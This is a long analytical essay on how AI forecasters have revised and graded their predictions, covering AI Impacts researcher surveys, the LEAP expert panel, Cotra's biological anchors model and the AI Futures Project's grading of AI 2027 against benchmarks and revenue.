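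Adding up the companies' revenues has become harder, though. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, so Anthropic's more generous accounting was affecting a growing share of the total. SpaceX has also bought xAI, which may make xAI's revenue harder to separate out.

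Productivity is harder still to measure. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools than without them. It began a larger trial that August but considers the results unreliable, because more programmers now refuse to take part if it means working without AI (METR 2026). Those who refuse may be the ones who benefit most, so the trial probably understates the gain. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects these figures are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied.

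The question on public opinion uses YouGov polls on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The last result before the survey was −11, meaning that the share who thought the drawbacks were greater was 11 points larger than the share who thought the benefits were. The odds on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* implied a median of about −14 for the last poll of 2026. The choice of poll matters, because a David Shor poll that Cotra cites found optimists about AI ahead of pessimists by about 4 points.

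## Repeated surveys of researchers and a standing expert panel

The AI Digest survey drew whoever came across it. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, instead invites everyone who recently published at certain leading AI conferences. It has asked much the same questions since 2016, with a new group each time. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same people every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Respondents to both have come to expect faster progress, but AI has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026.

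### Why it matters whether the same people answer

The average answer can change between two surveys of different people because opinions changed or because different kinds of people replied. Both may have happened in the AI Impacts surveys, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when they expanded from two conferences to six. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, compared with 4% for a larger survey that AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses. Korzekwa and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

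Asking the same people twice removes this problem and measures change more precisely. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of *σ*, each round has *n* respondents, and the correlation between one person's two answers is *ρ*. The standard error of the average change is *σ*√(2/*n*) with different people and *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*) with the same people. If *ρ* is 0.6, a panel of 264 measures change as precisely as two separate samples of 660 each.

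Panels have their own weaknesses. Of LEAP's 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, only 264 completed both the first and eighth surveys. Those who stay may also become less typical of their field, because they think about these questions every month.

### How the AI Impacts dates moved

AI Impacts asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

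| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for every task hardly moved in the six years to 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for every occupation first moved later and then moved 48 years earlier. The remaining wait fell by a little over a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations.

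Researchers changed their forecasts of specific achievements much less. Of the 32 narrower milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of about one year earlier. If the wait for a milestone ten years away had also shrunk by a third, its date would have moved about two and a half years. Respondents seem to have changed their minds more about the distant future than about the next decade, for which forecasts are easier to check.

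These surveys cannot show that any individual learned something, because the same people did not answer each time. Even if they had, a shift to an earlier median date would not have to mean that anyone had made a mistake. A forecaster can reasonably expect their own median date to move earlier, though they cannot reasonably expect their probability for a fixed year to move in a particular direction.

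### Every task and every occupation

In 2023 the forecast date for every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. That gap was about five times as large as the change in the task date between the two surveys, so the choice of question affected the forecast more than the intervening progress in AI did.

The gap is odd because an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. In 2016, some respondents expected the occupation of AI researcher alone to take almost 90 years to automate, while others expected machines to do every task within 45 years.

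Korzekwa and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they note other differences between the questions. Only respondents asked about tasks are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Without that assumption, someone who worries about war or strict regulation might give a later date, though probably not 69 years later. Respondents asked about occupations first forecast several specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, so they have difficult cases in mind when they reach the general question. "Task" may also suggest a short, well-defined piece of work, while an occupation includes deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for it.

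Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some people for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asked others for the chance that it would happen by certain years. The second form tends to produce later dates.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the headline date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. Suppose five researchers' curves give chances of 90%, 80%, 40%, 30% and 10% by 2047. The average is 50%, so the survey would report 2047. The median is 40%, so an analyst who used medians would report a later year.

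One could also treat the two questions as versions of the same question and weight them equally, which would put the combined chance by 2047 between 30% and 50% and the 50% date between 2047 and 2116. The shift from 2022 to 2023 is more reliable than either date because the wording stayed the same.

### Milestones whose dates can be checked

The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones, and we can now check some of them:

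| Milestone | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | A fast research robot managed 30 to 40 garments an hour that year, far slower than a person |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
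| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students | 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90 |

These four examples are too few to measure bias, and even well-calibrated 50% dates should be too early about half the time. But a 25-year error on the Putnam is hard to explain as bad luck, and it is consistent with the record on other mathematics questions. The laundry forecast erred in the other direction, so these researchers did not underestimate progress on every task.

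In 2023, respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose) without human help. They said the same about building a payment-processing website. RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, includes a fine-tuning task, and by the end of 2025 the best agent's average score on the tasks it ran was higher than that of the experts' reference solutions. AI therefore probably reached the first milestone early. Whether it has reached the second depends on how secure and complete the website has to be.

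AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a newer report from the project, describes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They still expected slow progress in mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI solved a famous open problem less than two years after the survey.

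### Who is on the LEAP panel

LEAP's experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute plans to continue the monthly surveys through 2028. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and their explanations in the first three surveys total 1.7 million words.

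The early waves showed little sign that economists were more skeptical about AI than employees of AI companies. The institute compared pairs of professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Each profession has only about a hundred members or fewer, so small differences could still exist. Individuals disagreed much more than professions did. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

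Later waves have covered AI research, robotics, the economy and security. The fifth asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. The ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms.

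### A question about votes that the institute reported as a probability

The first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human programmer and develops new cancer cures on its own. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

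The blogger titotal shows why this was wrong in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a panelist is sure that progress will be moderate, but also sure that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. This panelist should answer 23%, despite giving rapid progress no chance. Another panelist might think there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. This panelist's expected vote share is also 23%, but here it equals the probability of rapid progress. Because both panelists give the same answer, we cannot distinguish their views from the survey.

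The institute asked about votes because no measurement can settle which scenario has come true, but it can count votes and reward people for predicting them. After the criticism in November 2025, it corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Another critic complained that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. One organizer replied that panelists who expected less could still choose it as the best match. That is a fair defense, but a vote for "slow" could then reflect very different expectations. A later wave avoided the first problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that human-level AI exists.

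### How individual panelists revised their forecasts

In the summer of 2025, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question nine months later. These are the averages for people who answered both times:

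| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed about half the gap between the two groups. They may have learned more from the intervening months, or they may have read the experts' forecasts, which the institute published in November 2025.

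Some people changed their forecasts by much more than the small average changes suggest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level. Some of this is probably noise, since few people could reproduce a set of probabilities for ten levels after nine months even if their opinion had not changed. AI Impacts could not have detected these opposite changes, because it surveys different people each time.

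These forecasts are for a fixed year, so if they keep rising in later waves, the panelists were probably under-reacting. A single rise is weak evidence of that, because the panelists all saw the same news, and one surprisingly fast year could justify nearly all of them raising their forecasts.

### Eight-hour software tasks

In the same wave, panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but here they expected faster progress. They still expected AI to have a slightly smaller overall impact by 2040 than the experts did.

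The superforecasters' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours, and the experts' was 3.4. METR's May result for Mythos nearly reached both. About 8.4 months of the year remained when the survey began, so going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 required doubling about every seven months, the long-run trend METR had originally estimated. Among recent models, the 50% time horizon had been doubling about every four months. At that pace, the 80% time horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd, a panel member, forecast 6 hours.

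The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings. If that takes from the end of 2026 until some time in 2030, each doubling takes at least 29 months, about four times as long as the experts' forecast for 2026 implies. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling time of 10 to 20 months, which is a less abrupt slowdown. A group's medians may not match any one person's view, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But people asked for a date may also choose a round number like 2030 without checking it against their other forecasts.

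### Panel forecasts that AI has overtaken

| Question | Panel's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

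The programming forecast failed fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025. But a reader of the institute's article pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 hard problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The experts' 14% amounted to about two problems. The leading models at the time of the survey had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. A forecaster who noticed this could have expected a single model to reach that total soon.

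The panel's FrontierMath forecasts were also poor. Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did, but AI had reached 40% a year before then and reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of experts had expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

The forecast for work assisted by AI was closer. It also implied little growth, since the share was already about 4.1% in November 2024. According to Todd, most panelists were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

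As with Todd's list, forecasts for the end of 2026 that look too high cannot yet count as errors, but forecasts that AI beat a year or more early already do. The institute hopes to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other subjects. Surveying a new sample each time would not allow this, because nobody could match a respondent's accurate forecasts with their later opinions.

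### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In LEAP's second wave, respondents estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, while a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

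AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Judged by the mathematics alone, most panelists expected far too little.

The question's rules complicate this judgment. If AI only assisted, five specialists would have to agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without it. Because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years, a solution also has to appear by the end of 2028 and win acceptance promptly to count by the end of 2030. A panelist who gave these steps reasonable chances of, say, 40% and 50% would have forecast 20%.

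Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave 40% for 2030, thought these rules might explain why others gave lower probabilities. He had also given weight to a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, although OpenAI solved one first.

The 2030 question could still resolve No. The Poincaré conjecture was the only prize problem solved before AI, and the institute took seven years after a proof was published to decide that it met the conditions for the prize. The same delay would push acceptance of the Navier–Stokes solution to 2033. A 20.4% forecast would then earn an excellent Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.63 if the institute accepts a solution in time. Todd calls his forecast of 7% by the end of 2027 "woefully off", but it will probably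 score well under the panel's rules.

The 2040 question leaves much more time for acceptance. If it resolves Yes, the quarter of experts who gave 30% or less will each have a Brier score of at least 0.49 on it, about twice as bad as a forecast of 50%.

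## Forecasters who publish and grade their own predictions

A few forecasters publish the reasons for their predictions and later check both the reasons and the numbers. Their records show how they respond when a prediction is wrong, whereas surveys and panels seldom record why people changed their minds. Some change one number, while others rebuild the model behind it or look for another way to forecast. These forecasters are too few to represent forecasters in general. Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the longest records. Kokotajlo and Lifland are members of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

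### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when companies would be able to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as a person. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she based her guesses on biology. Several started from the human brain, and one was based on the computation done by all animal brains over the history of evolution. She took a weighted average of these "biological anchors", then projected how quickly companies would reach that amount by buying more computation and finding algorithms that used it more efficiently. The amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms is called effective compute. Her median date was about 2050.

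In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, compares Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with what happened. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8-fold (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
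| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, companies would reach that amount in about 22 years at the assumed rate and about 12 at the actual rate. Correcting only the assumption about algorithmic efficiency shortens the 22 years to 13, so that assumption accounts for most of the error.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single paper's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress of 30% a year, which means halving about every 32 months, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on AGI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, and matching AlexNet had become an easy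 task.

She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. But the model used a single number for the rate of that progress instead of a range, so her doubts about it did not widen the final forecast. That forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

Crox put the newer data into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, and got 2030 for AGI. Alexander finds this encouraging because it matches what many forecasters now expect, but the match shows only agreement with current opinion. Neither 2030 nor 2050 has arrived, so the retrospective can test the model's inputs but not yet its date for AGI.

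### Whether one wrong number explains the error

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may also have made a date around 2050 feel reasonable. If so, Cotra might have adjusted some other number to keep that date even if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly. Alexander replied that she had little choice of estimate because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. Her report cites a second, older study, but it suggested similar or slower progress. Even without her adjustment, the AlexNet rate is about 70% a year, far below 200%.

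When Cotra revised her timelines in 2022, she raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median to 2040. One reason was that she now considered it enough for AI to automate AI research, even if it could not yet automate the rest of science. She had also found that her starting figure for how much computation a dollar buys was nearly ten times too low. She changed the model as well as the date, but none of her changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, which was the model's largest error.

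She said the changes came more from thinking and talking with people than from events. She also described pressure against a large revision, which would make her earlier judgment look worse, and pressure to expect AI soon, as most of her friends did. Nobody can measure how much either pressure mattered, but her changes of mind are weaker evidence of learning from results than they might seem.

### From third place to a forecast that lasted two months

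Cotra came third among the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. She answered on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, so most of the people she beat knew about o3 when they answered and she did not. But she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and greatly underestimated revenue.

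In January Cotra (2026) reviewed those forecasts and made new ones for the end of 2026. On benchmarks she stayed close to the trend, with a median of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index when extrapolation gave about 170. On revenue she was bolder than the year before. She mistakenly described her median of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, which would have matched her best guess at the previous year's growth. It is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

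Her median forecast for METR's 50% task time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Continuing that trend from Claude Opus 4.5's result would give somewhat under 20 hours by December. She added a few hours because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend. Her median implied a doubling time of about 5.2 months, and her 80th percentile implied about 3.9 months. By March, the middle estimate among Manifold traders matched her 80th percentile.

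By then she had given up on the forecast. METR, where she now works, had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that agents' time horizons would probably exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To get there from 12 hours in February, time horizons would have to double about every 3.3 months.

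The new measurement alone would not justify such a large revision, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the low end is barely above the previous model's score. But Cotra had other evidence. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

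She also had a new argument about long tasks. A team can split a month-long project into parts, even though several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. If most long projects are really collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to manage each other through projects of any size, and the time horizon would rise sharply. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

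The March forecast assumed a different pattern of progress as well as a steeper trend. It may never get a proper score, because METR's tasks are too short to measure a time horizon of 100 hours.

### Ten milestones, seven months in

In January Cotra had also named two tasks in each of five areas. She thought there was about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do the easier one by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. On Planned Obsolescence (2026) she reviewed where all ten stood on 13 August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

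| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film from one paragraph | Nearly | Make a 10-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
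| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

The unclear cases show how much discretion a grader has. Fable thought that an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone reporting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's view. On the mathematics paper, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that agents could not yet explain their work well enough to write the paper alone. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast, so she was inclined to count it.

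Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities implied that AI would reach five of the ten by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly. AI had reached three or four, depending on the paper, which is between on schedule and 30% ahead. Her higher estimate must therefore depend partly on how close the remaining tasks seemed. It also depends on mathematics, where AI was far ahead of her forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on track.

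She had also forecast more extreme outcomes for 2026: 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outperforms the leading expert in every field, 2.5% for AI that could survive without people, and 0.5% for a permanent loss of control. In August she declined to raise these automatically, because she had chosen the ten tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. By then she also preferred to define automated research as the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI agents. In January her test had been whether firing the humans would slow progress by less than 25%. She expects both to happen at about the same time, but changing a definition before the outcome is known gives a forecaster more freedom when grading the forecast.

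### Measuring events against a scenario

Kokotajlo and Lifland made their predictions in the form of a story, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain that they checked whether the world was roughly following the story, estimated how fast events were moving compared with it, and stretched the rest of its timeline to match.

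OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two or three. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario.

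Overall, they put progress in 2025 at 58% to 66% of the story's pace. At 65%, the 21 months from publication to January 2027, when the story's rapid takeoff begins, become about 32. The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. This is sensible because they are much less sure what a given amount of computation will produce than how much there will be. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. But simply stretching the story's first 21 months puts takeoff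 in spring 2027 at 84% and in spring 2028 at 58%, and both percentages come from the same results.

An error in a graph can change a forecast's grade. When *AI 2027* came out, the group that published it shared a curve of how METR's time horizons would grow if its scenario were right. An outside critic read the model's code and found that the curve did not match what the model usually produced, and the group agreed. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected curve, which is the fair comparison for testing the model. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the published curve, which is the fair comparison for testing what the group told the public.

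The qualitative predictions were harder to grade, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace. One was that OpenBrain's rivals would be three to nine months behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the real gap was at most two months, and a reader objected that they had not named the leading company.

In August the group graded the story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and put progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Progress had probably sped up, but the group had also dropped some predictions from the grading. These were the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one on SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow, and some older ones about computing power. Their worst miss was public concern about AI, which had not risen in the poll they were using. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI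 projects into one national effort, which happens in the story in mid-2026.

### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved

*AI 2027* was never the authors' median forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list their median dates for AGI as far back as they can find them. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some early entries come from questions with other definitions.

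| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 (approximate) | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Lifland's first big change followed the June 2022 result on MATH. He acknowledged in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that the result was even further outside his forecast than outside the Hypermind group's. He had been discounting short timelines because he thought that people who work on AI risk are a self-selected group. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he gives the MATH result as one reason for moving his median to 2050. The other two were Kokotajlo's work and Lifland's second thoughts about his own hesitation.

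His next two changes were larger in total, moving his median from 2050 to 2035 between 2022 and mid-2024. He says he forgets exactly why, but mentions GPT-4 and spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. After that he kept better notes. For example, he moved from 2035 to 2032 because an early version of the group's model gave earlier dates than he expected and RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed.

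Press coverage made the lengthening of timelines in 2025 look bigger than it was. Several newspapers compared 2027, which had been the forecasters' single most likely year, with medians published later. A forecast's median can be years later than its most likely year. Kokotajlo's median moved back by between two and three years from April 2025 to January 2026, and Lifland's by about four.

### A new model, then new numbers

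Most of that lengthening came from changes to the model rather than from events. The 2025 model gave 2027 or 2028 for a "superhuman coder", depending on the variant. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, which gave 2032. The new model extends METR's time horizons to the length at which a company could replace all its programmers, then adjusts for changes in computing power, staff and the help AI gives to researchers. The old model assumed that AI would speed up research a great deal before it could do all the coding, and the new one assumes a smaller speedup.

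Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. When it gave December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, he forecast 2030, to allow for mistakes he had not found. He was later glad he had, and made a similar adjustment to the new model. Allowing for undiscovered mistakes could help with any forecast, but so far the only evidence that it helped here comes from the new model, since no superhuman coder has arrived yet.

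In April 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports new medians for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time they kept the model and changed its numbers. Both had thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

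On a steady trend, cutting the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. Nobody can observe what the required horizon is, so that part of the change is pure judgment. One model also influenced his forecast twice, as a point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement.

By August the group wanted to rely less on that guess, so Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One is based on revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. On those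 estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which gives an arrival date of around May 2028.

The starting figure is very uncertain. METR's most recent trial found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027. The method uses a present-day quantity that researchers can try to measure, in place of a requirement they can't observe.

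All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The methods are less independent than three separate forecasters would be, because the same person chose the inputs to each. The group admits it may have been biased toward confirming what it already believed. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his.

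In the same update, they clarified that their dates assume companies move as fast as technically possible. Some of them had already been forecasting on that basis, although their published notes suggested that they allowed for slowdowns. The clarification is useful, but it will make the dates harder to grade. If governments restrict AI and the Automated Coder arrives in 2032, nobody will know for certain whether Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast was wrong.

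AI Futures Project had planned to revise its timelines every quarter, but it posted no further update between 16 August and late November 2026. Its only new item in that period was Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

### Who grades their own forecasts

Staff at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, did well on the one test that others graded. In the 2025 survey, those who gave their names came 10th (Jonas Vollmer), 16th (Thomas Larsen) and 41st (Kokotajlo) out of 413. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who, like him, answered before the o3 announcement. All three expected too much progress on at least one benchmark, but they beat most people on Cybench and on public concern. Lifland's rank is not public because he had promised to stay anonymous, since he helped decide how to resolve and score the questions.

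These rankings are evidence of forecasting skill over one year, with some selection effects, because staff could choose whether to reveal their names and their group had helped pick the questions. Like the survey's other results, the rankings provide little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

People who publish reviews of their own forecasts are also unusual because they must have made predictions specific enough to fail, kept them, and expected to gain something from admitting errors. One reader of Lifland's retrospective urged him to put a new version on his website, arguing that a visible record would make *AI 2027* more credible. Credibility is a good reason to publish a review, but concern about it might also deter people with poor records.

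Some forecasters don't grade their own predictions, but other people sometimes do it for them. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many predictions and marks several as false. One social media user predicted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, would reach 75% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 37.2%. Another predicted that a small model that learned continuously would match GPT-4 within six months. A public quiz can also reach people who would never write a retrospective. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini ran one on the future of AI and found that participants were overconfident.

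## How saturated benchmarks and faster progress weaken the feedback

People can only learn from their forecasts if someone can measure the outcome, and this has become harder since 2025. AI has reached top scores on important benchmarks, the pace of progress has changed while forecasters were still learning the old one, and high scores don't always mean that AI does well in real work. Researchers have introduced new measures, but these have weaknesses too.

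### Benchmarks at their ceiling

When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

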